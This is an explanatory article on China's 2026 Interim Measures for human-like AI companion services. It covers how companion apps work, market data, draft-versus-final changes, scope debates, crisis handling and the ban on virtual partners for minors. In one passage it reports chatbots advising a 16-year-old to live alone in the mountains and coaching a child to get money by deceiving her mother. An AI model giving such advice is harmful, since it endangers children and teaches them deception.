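# China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services and the withdrawal of AI companions

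## AI companions in China before the rules

An AI companion is a computer character that acts as a person's partner, relative, friend or confidant over months or years. The person types or talks to it, usually on a phone, and a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) generates the replies. By 2025, millions of people in China were using such characters. The government's first rules for them, the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI-Based Anthropomorphic Interactive Services (the Measures), took effect on 15 July 2026. The legal term "anthropomorphic interactive service" means AI that simulates a person's character, thinking and way of speaking in sustained emotional interaction with the public. The company that offers such a service is the "provider".

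The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. They also forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence, which they do not define, in users of any age. Around the same date, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed the chatbot features people had used to build companions. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how users discussed the removals on the social network RedNote. They note that the Measures contain no general ban on virtual partners for adults, and that the timing alone cannot prove that the Measures caused any particular company's decision.

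### How a companion works

A language model takes in text and generates a likely continuation. By itself it does not retain anything between exchanges, so a companion's lasting character comes from the software around the model. Each time the user sends a message, that software assembles a longer text containing a description of the persona, stored facts about the user and earlier conversations, the most recent part of the chat, and the new message. The model continues this text as the persona would. The app then displays the reply or converts it to speech, and saves the exchange for later use.

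Users write the persona description in ordinary language and put real work into it. *跟AI谈恋爱，年轻人图什么？*, a feature on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), includes interviews with five pseudonymous adults who pay for AI companionship. One of them, Zhao Ning, a 28-year-old in Chengdu, spent about two weeks rewriting an AI boyfriend's persona. Zhao Ning instructed it to use a pet name, talk less, answer back now and then, and not rush to urge kindness when Zhao Ning was swearing about somebody. After that, the character could pick up a conversation without having the background explained.

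Memory is a weak point of companion apps because a model can take in only so much text at once, and longer texts cost more to process. Apps therefore keep only a selection of the past and often charge for a larger one. On Xingye, one of the leading companion apps, free users get a short memory. A user of another app sometimes bought a monthly memory pack for 50 yuan (about seven dollars). When earlier parts of a story are no longer in the stored material, the character responds to them as if they were new. One interviewee dealt with this by searching old social media posts for important dates and adding them to the persona description, which is sent to the model with every message.

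Some apps add a voice, and some have the character start conversations. Another interviewee built a copy of a pop idol on the app BIMOBIMO, choosing its personality, manner of speech and voice. The character messaged and called unprompted, and every day it wrote a diary entry about what the two had discussed. This is technically a small step, because the software simply runs the model without waiting for the user to write.

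*人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025), a briefing from the Chinese research institute CCID (赛迪研究院), found that companion apps run mainly on large models in the cloud, which users reach through a phone or computer. CCID distinguishes these apps from physical companions, such as plush toys with a built-in model. Users may have a copy of the chat log and the persona text, but the provider holds the model, the memory store and the account. Yuan and colleagues call this "infrastructural dependence", meaning that a relationship that matters to the user continues only as long as the provider's system does.

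A provider can end a companion by closing a feature. It can also change one by switching models, because a different model given the same persona will write differently. In February 2023, the American companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority took action against it. Users kept their accounts and characters, but some concluded that their companion was no longer the same one. Users who move to another provider give that company the same control. Rebuilding the character on their own computer gives them more independence, but it takes equipment and skill that many lack.

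### Chatbots with agents, and companion apps

People in China kept companions in two sorts of product, and the events of July 2026 make little sense without the difference.

The first is the general chatbot, an assistant for questions, homework and office work. Doubao belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Qwen belongs to the e-commerce company Alibaba; and Yuanbao belongs to Tencent, which also runs the messaging app WeChat. All three let users create a *zhinengti*, or "agent", which here means a character inside the chatbot with its own persona and history, such as a grammar tutor or a husband. Most writing on AI uses "agent" to mean a program that carries out tasks. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, users could set an agent's identity, tone, field of expertise and style of conversation. Each agent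 kept a separate chat history, so users could switch between agents without mixing contexts.

Dedicated companion apps exist solely for their characters. The three most relevant here are Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao. Maoxiang belongs to ByteDance, and Caixin's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) uses the English name BagelBell for it. Xingye comes from MiniMax, an AI company that sells a similar app, Talkie. The South China Morning Post reported that China Literature, Tencent's online fiction business, released Zhumengdao in 2023; Maoxiang followed in March 2024. ByteDance and Tencent thus owned both kinds of product.

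Many people on these apps talk to characters written by strangers. Xingye's authors go by *zaima*, roughly "the kid's mum". They swap advice on personas and get a share of what users spend on gifts for a character once it draws enough traffic. One author in the TMTPost feature had a character reach the top ten of the daily chart. Moderators used to approve this author's characters almost immediately, but a recent one went through 23 revisions before approval.

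The two kinds of product differ greatly in size. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026. The Next Web, citing the tracker Aicpb.com, put Maoxiang at 4.7 million and Xingye at 4.6 million in December 2025. Doubao's total does not show how many of its users kept a companion there, and Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* says only that there were millions across Doubao and Qwen.

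The dedicated apps were also shrinking well before the Measures. KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype* reported that Maoxiang's monthly downloads on Apple devices fell from 2.64 million in January 2025 to 610,000 in May, and Xingye's from 4.86 million to 930,000. Caixin found that by June both apps had lost more than 12% of their monthly users in a year. Ai Qi, a lecturer in media studies at Shandong Normal University, argued in Guangming Daily's *AI陪伴“火”了，靠谱吗？* (2026) that companion products keep users longer than AI tools do, turn more of them into steady subscribers, and yield emotional data that is valuable for predicting behaviour and targeting recommendations. That view is hard to reconcile with the declines. Both may be right if a small group of devoted paying users stayed while the merely curious left. But the download figures deserve more weight, because they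 are measurements and Ai's remark is a general judgement.

### Who used companions, and for what

Romance is the best documented use. Two of the five people in the TMTPost feature came to AI companions from otome games, romance games in which mostly female players court scripted male characters and pay for new scenes. An AI character offers something similar without the script, often for less money. One of the two lives and works on a pig farm, separated from the outside world by a disinfection passage, and sees the same few colleagues every day. She set up a haughty, melancholy character of the type she liked in the games and talks to it in the dormitory after work. She told the reporters that she knows it is a program, and that she wants an answer when she feels like talking.

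Other companions imitated real people, including the pop idol on BIMOBIMO and people who had died. Fortune (2026) lists virtual versions of lost loved ones among the common kinds of companion in China. Just Security describes RedNote users who, after the July removals, mourned agents they had trained over years to talk like a dead relative or partner.

Older people appear in the sources mostly as users of simpler devices. Beijing Review's example is Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in the north-eastern city of Changchun, whose daughter gave her a smart speaker. For two years she has asked it every day about the weather and what to wear. Her daughter later taught her to use the AI assistant on her phone, which she asks about her diabetes and the yellowing leaves of her clivia. She values the AI because it does not lose patience when she repeats a question. Chen plainly treats it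 as company, but it is debatable whether a speaker or an assistant that answers household questions is a companion under the Measures.

It is harder to establish how common any of this was. A 2025 report from the research arm of Soul, a Chinese social networking app, found that close to 40% of young adults turn to AI every day for emotional connection. But Soul has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells connection to young adults, and turning to AI for comfort is a much broader category than keeping an AI companion. Children used AI this way too. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 national survey of minors in which more than a fifth said they only wanted to chat with AI.

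### How large the market was

Articles about the Measures often repeat three figures: a Chinese market of 50 billion yuan (about 7.4 billion dollars) in 2025, a forecast of more than 120 billion yuan by 2027, and a share of about 65% for users aged 18 to 24. Just Security cites state media for the first and the newspaper China Youth Daily for the other two. It does not name a forecaster for any of them.

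The 50 billion probably measures the whole "companionship economy", including paid human company. *AI陪伴的“热”与“惑”* (栾, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, gives the same number as a forecast for that economy, and its traditional forms include people who chat with others, care for them or travel with them for a fee. A rough calculation supports this reading. The Xingye author in the TMTPost feature, a keen user, spends about 100 yuan a month. If every monthly user of Maoxiang and Xingye spent that much, the two leading apps would together take in around 11 billion yuan a year, and many of their users pay nothing.

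Science and Technology Daily gave different figures in an article republished by the news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) as *AI陪伴市场一年暴增85%，孩子的情感正被算法接管* (2026). It put the "AI companion" market at 38.7 billion yuan in 2024, of which emotional companionship software made up only 1.211 billion, or about 3%. It forecast more than 59.5 billion by 2028, but did not make clear whether this meant the whole market or only the software. Software sales would have to grow almost fiftyfold in four years to reach that figure. If the forecast is for the whole market, it is half of what China Youth Daily expected for a year earlier. Invest in China's *"Companionship economy" gains traction in China* cites an industry report with a much higher figure for hardware, valuing the potential market for companion robots alone at nearly one trillion yuan.

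The 1.2 billion yuan figure is the most plausible of these numbers for the kind of software affected by the July removals, although it also has no named source. User counts are a better guide to scale, but it is also unclear what they cover. The research firm QuestMobile, whose data Caixin used, counted 71.9 million monthly users of "AI social apps" in August 2025. That is several times the combined audience of Maoxiang and Xingye, so the category must be broad. It is unclear whether the 65% figure describes users or spending. It is believable that most users were young, but the exact share is unreliable.

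### The issuing bodies and the main dates

Five bodies jointly issued the Measures as Order No. 21. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), lists them at the top. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, from online content to personal data. It wrote the draft and leads on the Measures. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and steers industrial policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms, software and electronics. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, including the units for online crime. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces competition and consumer law.

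The main dates run as follows:

- 27 December 2025: the CAC published the draft, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), and invited comments until 25 January 2026.
- 10 April 2026: the five bodies issued the final text, which left providers 96 days to prepare.
- 30 June: Tencent retired the agents in Yuanbao.
- By 4 July: ByteDance and Alibaba had announced that they would do the same in Doubao and Qwen.
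- 14 July: NetEase Cloud Music, a streaming service, closed its companion app Miaoshi, as The Next Web reported.
- 15 July: the Measures took effect, and agents in Doubao and Qwen stopped working. One of Alibaba's notices had given 10 July for some of them, a discrepancy that Yuan and colleagues could not resolve.
- 15 October: the cutoff that ByteDance had announced for Doubao users to view and save what remained of their agents' histories.

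## From the December 2025 draft to the final text: which services are covered

The draft and the final text both have 32 articles and share much of their wording. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes a full English translation of the draft, and its *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* includes one of the final text. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text matches the English on Articles 2, 13, 15 and 16, which contain the most disputed changes.

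Two commentaries also give the Article 2 definition in Chinese. Jia and Long (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, quote the draft version, and Chen Zihan (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, gives the final one. Only the final version describes "emotional interaction" as 持续性 ("sustained").

| Matter | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Art. 2: AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication and interacts emotionally with people | Art. 2: the emotional interaction must be sustained; it includes care, companionship and support |
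| Exemptions | None listed | Art. 2: customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, research and the like, if they involve no sustained emotional interaction |
| Meaning of "provider" | Art. 30: organisations and individuals that provide such services | No definition |
| Uses the state encourages | Art. 6: culture and companionship for older people, once providers have shown safety | Art. 6: adds care for children and support for special groups |
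| Forbidden conduct towards users | Art. 7: includes false promises, damage to relationships, emotional traps | Art. 8: includes excessive catering to users, inducing emotional dependence, emotional manipulation |
| Content of training data | Art. 10: must fit core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture | Art. 11: must fit core socialist values; traditional culture dropped |
| Training on users' conversations | Art. 15: separate consent for all interaction data | Art. 16: separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
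| Control of chat records | Art. 14: users can delete them; guardians can request deletion of a minor's | Art. 16: users can copy or delete them; no such right for guardians |
| Registration | Art. 11: minors and older users name a guardian and emergency contact | Art. 12: all users register and give necessary details such as age, guardian or emergency contact |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | Art. 11: a human operator takes over; the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Art. 13: the provider assists or otherwise intervenes, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
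| Minors | Art. 12: companionship with a guardian's consent | Art. 14: no virtual partners or relatives |
| Older users | Art. 13: no imitation of their relatives or of others with a specific relationship to them | Art. 15: guidance, prominent warnings, prompt answers to requests for help |
| Reminder after two hours | Art. 17: to pause | Art. 18: to watch the time |
| Leaving a conversation | Art. 18: easy exit from "emotional companionship services" | Art. 19: easy exit from every covered service |
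| Closing a service | Art. 19: proper handling, for example by advance notice | Art. 20: advance notice, or a prompt announcement where that is impossible |
| Audits of minors' data | Art. 15: every year | Art. 17: no fixed interval |
| Penalties | Art. 29: warnings, correction orders, suspension | Art. 30: adds fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

### Why scope was the main dispute

Almost every duty in the draft applied to "anthropomorphic interactive services", so the draft's overall burden depended on how many products Article 2 covered. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out that the draft definition could fit nearly every public chatbot, because such programs write in a human manner and most will respond to a user's feelings if the user brings them up. The law firm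 Mayer Brown read the definition broadly in its client note *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), listing personalized virtual assistants and interactive chatbots alongside AI companions.

The draft's structure somewhat supported that reading. It placed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", a term it did not define. If companions were a special class of regulated service, the draft presumably covered other services too.

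The draft's most burdensome duty concerned training data. Geopolitechs explains that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' conversations unless users opt out, because the national standard for generative AI safety allows it. The draft would have reversed this default by letting providers train only on the conversations of people who had given separate consent, meaning consent to this specific use. Geopolitechs expected companies to end up with almost none of this data, which they value highly for improving their models. Such a rule would burden a companion app, but for a general chatbot it could slow the development of the model behind all of a company's AI products.

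Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC meant to include every chatbot, because officials had spent three years streamlining compliance to avoid damaging China's position in AI. Singer and Sheehan thought the CAC might instead apply the rules to a kind of behaviour, so that the same product would be covered during some conversations and not others. That approach needs a precise definition of when ordinary dialogue becomes emotional, which the draft lacked. Jia and Long thought the term "emotional interaction" might need further clarification, and Geopolitechs considered it more a description than a finished legal term. The draft plainly covered a virtual boyfriend, but it might or might not cover a character for practising spoken English, depending on the character's purpose, its design and the depth of the user's relationship with it.

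### The final definition and its exemptions

The regulators relied mainly on the word "sustained" to define which services are covered. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treats it as the deciding element of the definition. The Measures cover long-term emotional companionship but not a single exchange with a customer-service bot.

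Chen thinks duration matters because a companion might send a thousand messages, each lawful, that add up to emotional manipulation. Earlier Chinese rules on AI content dealt with finished outputs, such as a text or a video, that a moderator can check, label or delete. Checking a companion's messages one at a time would not reveal the harm, so Chen argues that the law has to regulate the design of the interaction.

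The final text drops the draft's separate class of "emotional companionship services" and extends the easy exit reserved for that class to every covered service. This suggests that the regulators meant the covered services as a whole to be about as broad a category as companionship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the category that way, naming AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationship services.

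Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt from the Measures only where they involve no sustained emotional interaction, so a company cannot exempt a product just by calling it a study aid. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, interprets this condition as a test of the product's core service. In Zhang's view, the Measures cover a product if it aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship, but not merely because it has a voice or a personality.

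Zhang also recognises a problem with sorting products by type, since people become dependent on general assistants such as ChatGPT too. Zhang cites a February 2026 review of 71 news reports about generative AI chatbots, which described 36 mental health crises, including suicides and psychiatric admissions. News reports over-represent the worst cases and cannot show how common such crises are, but they do show that the risk is not confined to apps sold as companions.

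Judging a service by its aim would give companies some certainty, but Article 2 describes what a provider offers to the public and doesn't mention "aim" or "core service". A general chatbot that people confide in for months arguably offers sustained emotional interaction, whatever its makers intended.

Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) reports the view of Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, on how this applies to the agents that users build inside chatbots. Sang says the Measures cover companion and role-play agents but not agents for tasks. In Sang's view, long-term memory combined with a set persona makes an interaction sustained and emotional. A grammar tutor can have both, and Sang accepts that the two kinds of agent still need a clearer dividing line. The retired teacher in Changchun who asks her phone for household advice is probably using an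 exempt service.

### Hong Yanqing's test

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the standards committee TC260, proposed a way to draw the line while the draft was under revision. As Singer and Sheehan report it, a dialogue counts as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria:

1. The AI has a capability to recognise emotions, and that capability is active.
2. The results of the recognition affect the model's output.
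3. The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

Any dialogue that meets the second criterion also meets the first, because recognition can affect the replies only while it is running. In practice, the test therefore requires active recognition together with either an effect on the replies or an empathetic style. An empathetic style alone is not enough, so a customer-service bot that apologises warmly to everybody would not meet the test.

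A simple homework tutor marks the answer, explains the mistake and adds some praise. It does not track the pupil's mood, so it does not meet Hong's test for emotional interaction, however friendly it sounds. A more advanced tutor might detect frustration in a child's short, cross replies and switch to an easier problem. That meets the first two criteria, and Hong's test would class the dialogue as emotional interaction even though it is about schoolwork. The final Article 2 should still exempt this tutor as an educational service, as long as it uses the child's mood only to adjust the lesson. If it also becomes a friend the child talks to every evening, it no longer meets that condition.

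Suppose someone confides in a general chatbot every night about a failing marriage. A language model usually has no separate emotion detector that a company can switch on or off. It detects distress from the words in the same computation that produces the reply. If Hong's first criterion refers to a dedicated component, this conversation fails it and therefore the whole test. If the criterion includes implicit recognition, the conversation probably meets all three, because the model's tone softens and its replies tend to follow a pattern of acknowledging the feeling, sympathising and suggesting a next step. The same person's question about income tax the next morning would meet the first criterion at most.

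A company that wanted to apply the rules only to the night-time conversations would have to monitor every user's emotional state to find them. It would also need a measure of duration. Hong's criteria do not include one, and neither version of the Measures gives a number of days or messages. Months of nightly talks are sustained in any ordinary sense, but whether the Measures cover them depends on the unresolved question of whether Article 2 concerns the purpose of a service or what happens in it.

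A virtual boyfriend that notices the user sounds tired, asks why and answers tenderly meets all three of Hong's criteria. With a persona and a memory, it also clearly falls within Article 2. Hong's test gives an odd result only for a cruder product that sends the same affectionate messages whatever the user's mood. That product fails the test because it doesn't recognize emotion, yet it could still offer the sustained companionship that Article 2 names.

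Hong's proposal is more useful for borderline products than for obvious ones, and it has no legal force. TC260 had begun collecting submissions for a standard by February 2026. When the Measures took effect in July, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, still listed supporting standards among the next steps, according to Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

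### Chinese scholars' criticism of the definition

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Journal of Sun Yat-sen University, 2026) that "emotional interaction" is still highly abstract, even with "sustained" added. Software that answers questions about government services or explains a lesson also holds a conversation and responds at once. If officials read the definition broadly, they will impose costs on low-risk products and have less attention left for the services where people do become dependent.

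Dong and Wang offer four signs of a regulated service:

- The system keeps up many rounds of interaction with the same user.
- It adapts to that user's history and preferences.
- Its replies go beyond any task into comfort or companionship.
- Its main function is to build something like a human relationship.

A service need not show all four signs. The signs are more informative than the bare phrase in Article 2, but unlike Hong's test, they come with no threshold. Two officials could therefore disagree about the nightly chatbot, which adapts to the user and offers comfort over many rounds of conversation but is mainly a general assistant.

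They also redraft Article 2 so that it would cover services whose main function or feature is to establish, maintain or strengthen a sustained emotional relationship with a particular user. Their examples are AI pets and virtual companions, virtual idols that form lasting bonds with users, non-medical emotional counselling, and simulated relatives, teachers or colleagues. The redraft would exempt tools for tasks such as answering customers or explaining lessons, systems under test that are not open to the public, and video game characters that stick to the game and avoid subjects such as self-harm.

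The lists would settle many easy cases, but a homework tutor with the persona of a favourite teacher could still appear on both, as a simulated teacher and as a tool that explains lessons. The words "main function" would probably exclude general chatbots entirely, which is convenient for the large companies but leaves the chatbots' lonelier users without the protections in the Measures. The added words "or feature" support including general chatbots.

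Dong and Wang also criticise the Measures on who bears the duties. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual that provides the service, but the final text has no definition. Dong and Wang want to distinguish the company that runs a companion app from one that only supplies the underlying model and may not know how its customers use it. They would hold a supplier responsible for a companion app only to the extent that it knew, or should have known, about that use and could control it. Article 11 makes the division of duties less clear, because it regulates model training and so may cover those suppliers. Without a definition, it is also unclear whether the amateur authors who write characters for Xingye could count as providers under the Measures, a possibility raised by the draft's inclusion of individuals.

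### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

Article 11 of the draft required providers to be able to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to prepare template replies that would comfort users at risk and encourage them to seek help. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human operator had to take over the conversation.

Singer and Sheehan call the takeover a striking and logistically complicated requirement. Under the wide reading of Article 2, a chatbot of Doubao's size would have needed trained staff on call at all hours. Singer and Sheehan also report an objection from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, that a person who believes a sensitive conversation is private may be worse off when a stranger suddenly appears in it. This is a prediction, not a finding, but it is plausible because some people tell a machine things they would not tell a person.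 They might stop writing just when it is most important to keep them talking.

The final Article 13 no longer requires a human operator to take over the conversation, though a company may still choose to bring one in. When a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must promptly generate comforting content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must take necessary measures, such as offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider must now do the same in cases of major financial loss, where the draft prescribed comforting messages and offers of professional help for most users.

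The draft already required companies to contact somebody, but the duty probably covers more people now. Under the draft, only minors and older users had to name a contact when they registered, so the company might have had nobody to call for most adults. Article 12 of the final text extends this kind of registration detail to users in general. Part of Daum's worry still applies, since a user who thought the conversation was private may learn that the company has called a parent or spouse. But a relative can go to the person's home, which an operator in a chat window cannot do.

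Dong and Wang find a different gap in the Measures, which give special protection to minors and older people but make no separate provision for adults with a mental illness or an intellectual disability. They propose that these users name a contact at registration, and that providers get the contact's consent before offering emotional companionship. They describe the contact as a source of support and not a barrier to access, but a contact who refused consent would block access. The scheme would also require companies to find out who is mentally ill, and Dong and Wang concede that this information is sensitive and open to misuse.

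### Training data and older users

Singer and Sheehan had identified the consent rule for training as a prime candidate for softening, and the regulators did soften it. The draft required separate consent for "user interaction data or users' sensitive personal information". Article 16 of the final text requires it only for interaction data that is itself sensitive personal information. Under Chinese privacy law, that includes health information and all personal information about children under 14. Providers can therefore train on a chat about a television series under the old opt-out arrangement, but they need separate consent to train on one about the user's depression.

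That distinction is hard to apply to a companion's chat log, where the two subjects may be three lines apart. Duan and colleagues summarise the final rule as requiring separate consent for training data from anthropomorphic interaction, which is broader than its wording supports. They warn that companies may have to change their opt-out systems. The warning is reasonable even on the narrower reading, because a company that cannot reliably filter out sensitive passages has to ask every user for consent or leave companion chats out of training.

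Article 13 of the draft prohibited services that imitate an older user's relatives, or other people with a specific relationship to the user. Article 6 also encouraged AI companionship for older people, so the CAC was promoting such products while forbidding one of their most obvious forms. Article 15 of the final text drops the prohibition and requires providers to guide older people in healthy use, display safety risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. Geopolitechs counts the deletion among several that made the rules more practical to carry out.

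The December 2025 draft banned virtual relatives for older users and allowed them for minors with a guardian's consent. The final text bans them for minors and allows them for older users. A company may now offer an older widower a character that talks like his late wife, subject to the general prohibition on inducing emotional dependence. A separate draft on digital humans, which the CAC opened for comment in April 2026, would add conditions on the use of dead people's identities, according to Duan and colleagues.

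## The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors

The first sentence of Article 14 bars providers from offering a virtual relative, a virtual partner or another "virtual intimate relationship" to anyone under 18, even with a guardian's consent. CGTN (2026) reported that a CAC official acknowledged the benefits of human-like AI in education and elderly care but pointed to growing concern about the mental well-being of minors.

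### What Article 14 requires

The rest of the article concerns the covered services that minors may still use. In City-Yuwa's translation, it gives providers four further duties:

1. They must get the consent of a parent or other guardian before offering any other anthropomorphic interactive service to a child under 14.
2. They must build a minor mode with regular "reality reminders" and limits on time. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.
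3. They must take effective measures to identify minors, while protecting users' privacy and personal information.
4. When they identify a user as a minor, they must switch the service to minor mode or take another measure under state rules, and they must offer a way to appeal.

The article sets no number of minutes for the time limit and does not explain which measures count as "effective".

| | Under 14 | 14 to 17 | 18 and over |
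|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner or relative | Banned | Banned | Allowed, subject to the general rules |
| Other covered service | Guardian's consent, then minor mode | Minor mode | Allowed, subject to the general rules |
| Exempt service, such as a plain study tool | Outside the Measures | Outside the Measures | Outside the Measures |

Article 17 also requires a provider to get a guardian's consent before processing the personal information of a child under 14. The provider must audit its handling of all minors' data, either itself or through a specialist firm. Because all data about a child under 14 counts as sensitive, Article 16's consent rule for training covers every chat such a child has.

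China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) summarises item 4 of Article 8 as a ban on material for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. China Youth Daily's *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”* (2026), published before the Measures took effect, describes two conversations that show what this might cover. A 16-year-old in Sichuan asked an AI how to survive alone outside society, and it suggested camping by himself deep in the mountains. A mother in Wuhan posed as her nine-year-old daughter and asked how to get money for a concert ticket if her mother refused. The AI advised asking for small sums on other pretexts until she had enough. The first answer could lead a child to do something dangerous and the second arguably teaches a bad habit, whether or not the AI is playing a partner or relative.

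### Three examples

Suppose a 13-year-old practises English with an AI character that plays a teacher. If the character only corrects sentences and sets exercises, the education exemption applies rather than Article 14, although China's general privacy law still requires a guardian's consent to use the child's data. If the character also remembers the child's quarrels at school and offers comfort every evening, the interaction probably counts as sustained and emotional. If so, the provider needs a parent's consent for the service and must run it in minor mode, where the parent can block the character. The provider no longer needs consent once the child turns 14, but minor mode continues until 18.

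If a 16-year-old girl has a virtual older sister, the provider must withdraw the character even if both parents want it to stay, because it is a virtual relative. The duty falls on the company, and the Measures contain no penalty for the girl or her family. It can be hard to decide whether a character counts as a sister, because the Chinese word *jiejie* ("older sister") is also an ordinary way to address a slightly older woman who is not a relative. The company could rename the character as a senior schoolmate and keep its memory and manner the same. Whether that would be lawful depends on the phrase "virtual intimate relationship", which the Measures do not define and which might or might not cover a close friend. A cautious company will remove any doubtful character, and Just Security cites a Beijing Daily investigation that found only four tutoring characters left in Maoxiang's minor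 mode.

The draft rules on digital humans would also forbid virtual relatives and romantic partners for minors, CGTN reported, and extend to emotionally intimate relationships. Their wording is similarly general, so they would not settle what the ban covers.

Suppose a 20-year-old student with a virtual girlfriend talks a lot about exams, dormitories and strict parents, and the provider's software classes him as a minor. The provider switches him to minor mode, which removes the girlfriend. Article 14 entitles him to appeal, and Article 21 requires the provider to publish its procedure and time limit for complaints and to tell him the result. The Measures let the provider choose the time limit, and they do not specify what proof he must give or whether the provider must keep the character's history intact while he waits. He will probably have to show an identity document to the provider,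 which already holds his private conversations.

### What the 2025 survey measured

Reports on the Measures often cite a survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center in support of the ban. Between June and August 2025, a team led by the researcher Sun Hongyan questioned 8,563 primary and secondary pupils in seven provinces and province-level cities, including Beijing, Guangdong and Henan. According to *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？* (People's Daily, 2026), 61.7% of the pupils used AI, with shares of 60.0% in primary school and 56.1% in junior middle school.

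Three separate results all come to a little over 20%, which makes them easy to confuse. Zou (2026), in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*, gives two of them, and People's Daily gives the figure for chatting:

- 20.5% wanted to rely on AI for thinking instead of using their own minds.
- 21.5% chose the statement that they "only want to chat with AI" and not with real people.
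- 21% reported anxiety from using AI too much.

The wording of the second result varies. The state broadcaster CCTV, in *“AI带娃”靠谱吗?* (2025), described pupils as "inclined to" chat only with AI, which is much weaker than saying they only wanted to chat with AI.

The accounts also differ on whom the percentages describe. Xinhua's English report reads as though more than 20% of all the minors surveyed wanted to chat only with AI. People's Daily, however, reports that 46.4% of pupils who use AI would confide in it rather than in the people around them when troubled. At least some of the results do appear to be shares of AI users, because the survey found that 71.0% used AI for homework, which cannot be a share of all pupils if only 61.7% used AI at all. If the 21.5% who wanted to chat only with AI is also a share of users, it is about 13% of the whole sample.

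Another discrepancy suggests that the emotional questions measured attitudes more than habits. Only 35.2% of users listed chatting with AI or telling it their private thoughts among the things they did with it, while 46.4% said they would turn to it when troubled. Some pupils who said they would confide in AI apparently did not do so, and some who chose "only want to chat with AI" may likewise have been describing a mood. These pupils still deserve attention, but the survey asked about AI in general, including homework helpers, so the figures do not show how many children had a virtual partner or relative.

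China Youth Daily reported in *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位* (2026) that the wish to chat only with AI was most common among primary school pupils, at over 24%. Among pupils who got on badly with their teachers it reached 51.2%, nearly 30 percentage points above the figure for those who got on well. Bad relationships may push children towards AI, or heavy AI use may make school relationships worse. A survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations, but the first seems at least as likely. One pupil in Henan, whose parents work in Beijing, told the newspaper that she turned to AI after a quarrel because everyone around her thought she was in the wrong.

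### Finding out who is a minor

The ban works only if providers know which users are under 18. People's Daily cites official figures showing that China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, of whom 26.4%, or about 159 million, were 19 or younger. That group includes some adults aged 18 and 19 and many people who never use AI companions.

Asking users for their age is the simplest check, but also the easiest to evade. Apps in China can use a stronger check by requiring a phone number or national ID number, which links an account to a real person. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reported that several chatbots began requiring ID verification after the Measures took effect, as users arrived from Doubao and Qwen. However, this check can identify an adult instead of the minor using the account, because minors can register with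 an adult's ID or phone number, as Just Security notes.

Children can get past an age check without trying to. Ning Dan, headmaster of a rural primary school in Hunan, told Zou that many of his pupils use AI tools on their grandparents' phones because their parents work in distant cities. The provider then sees an account belonging to someone who is perhaps 65. These pupils' parents are also the least able to supervise them, so the age check may fail for the children who need it most.

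A provider can try to catch minors on borrowed accounts by looking for signs of childhood in the conversations, such as mentions of fifth-grade homework or a bedtime. Such a system will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. As a hypothetical example, suppose an app has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so one flag in three would be wrong, and it would still miss 10,000 minors. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more minors but also misclassify more adults.

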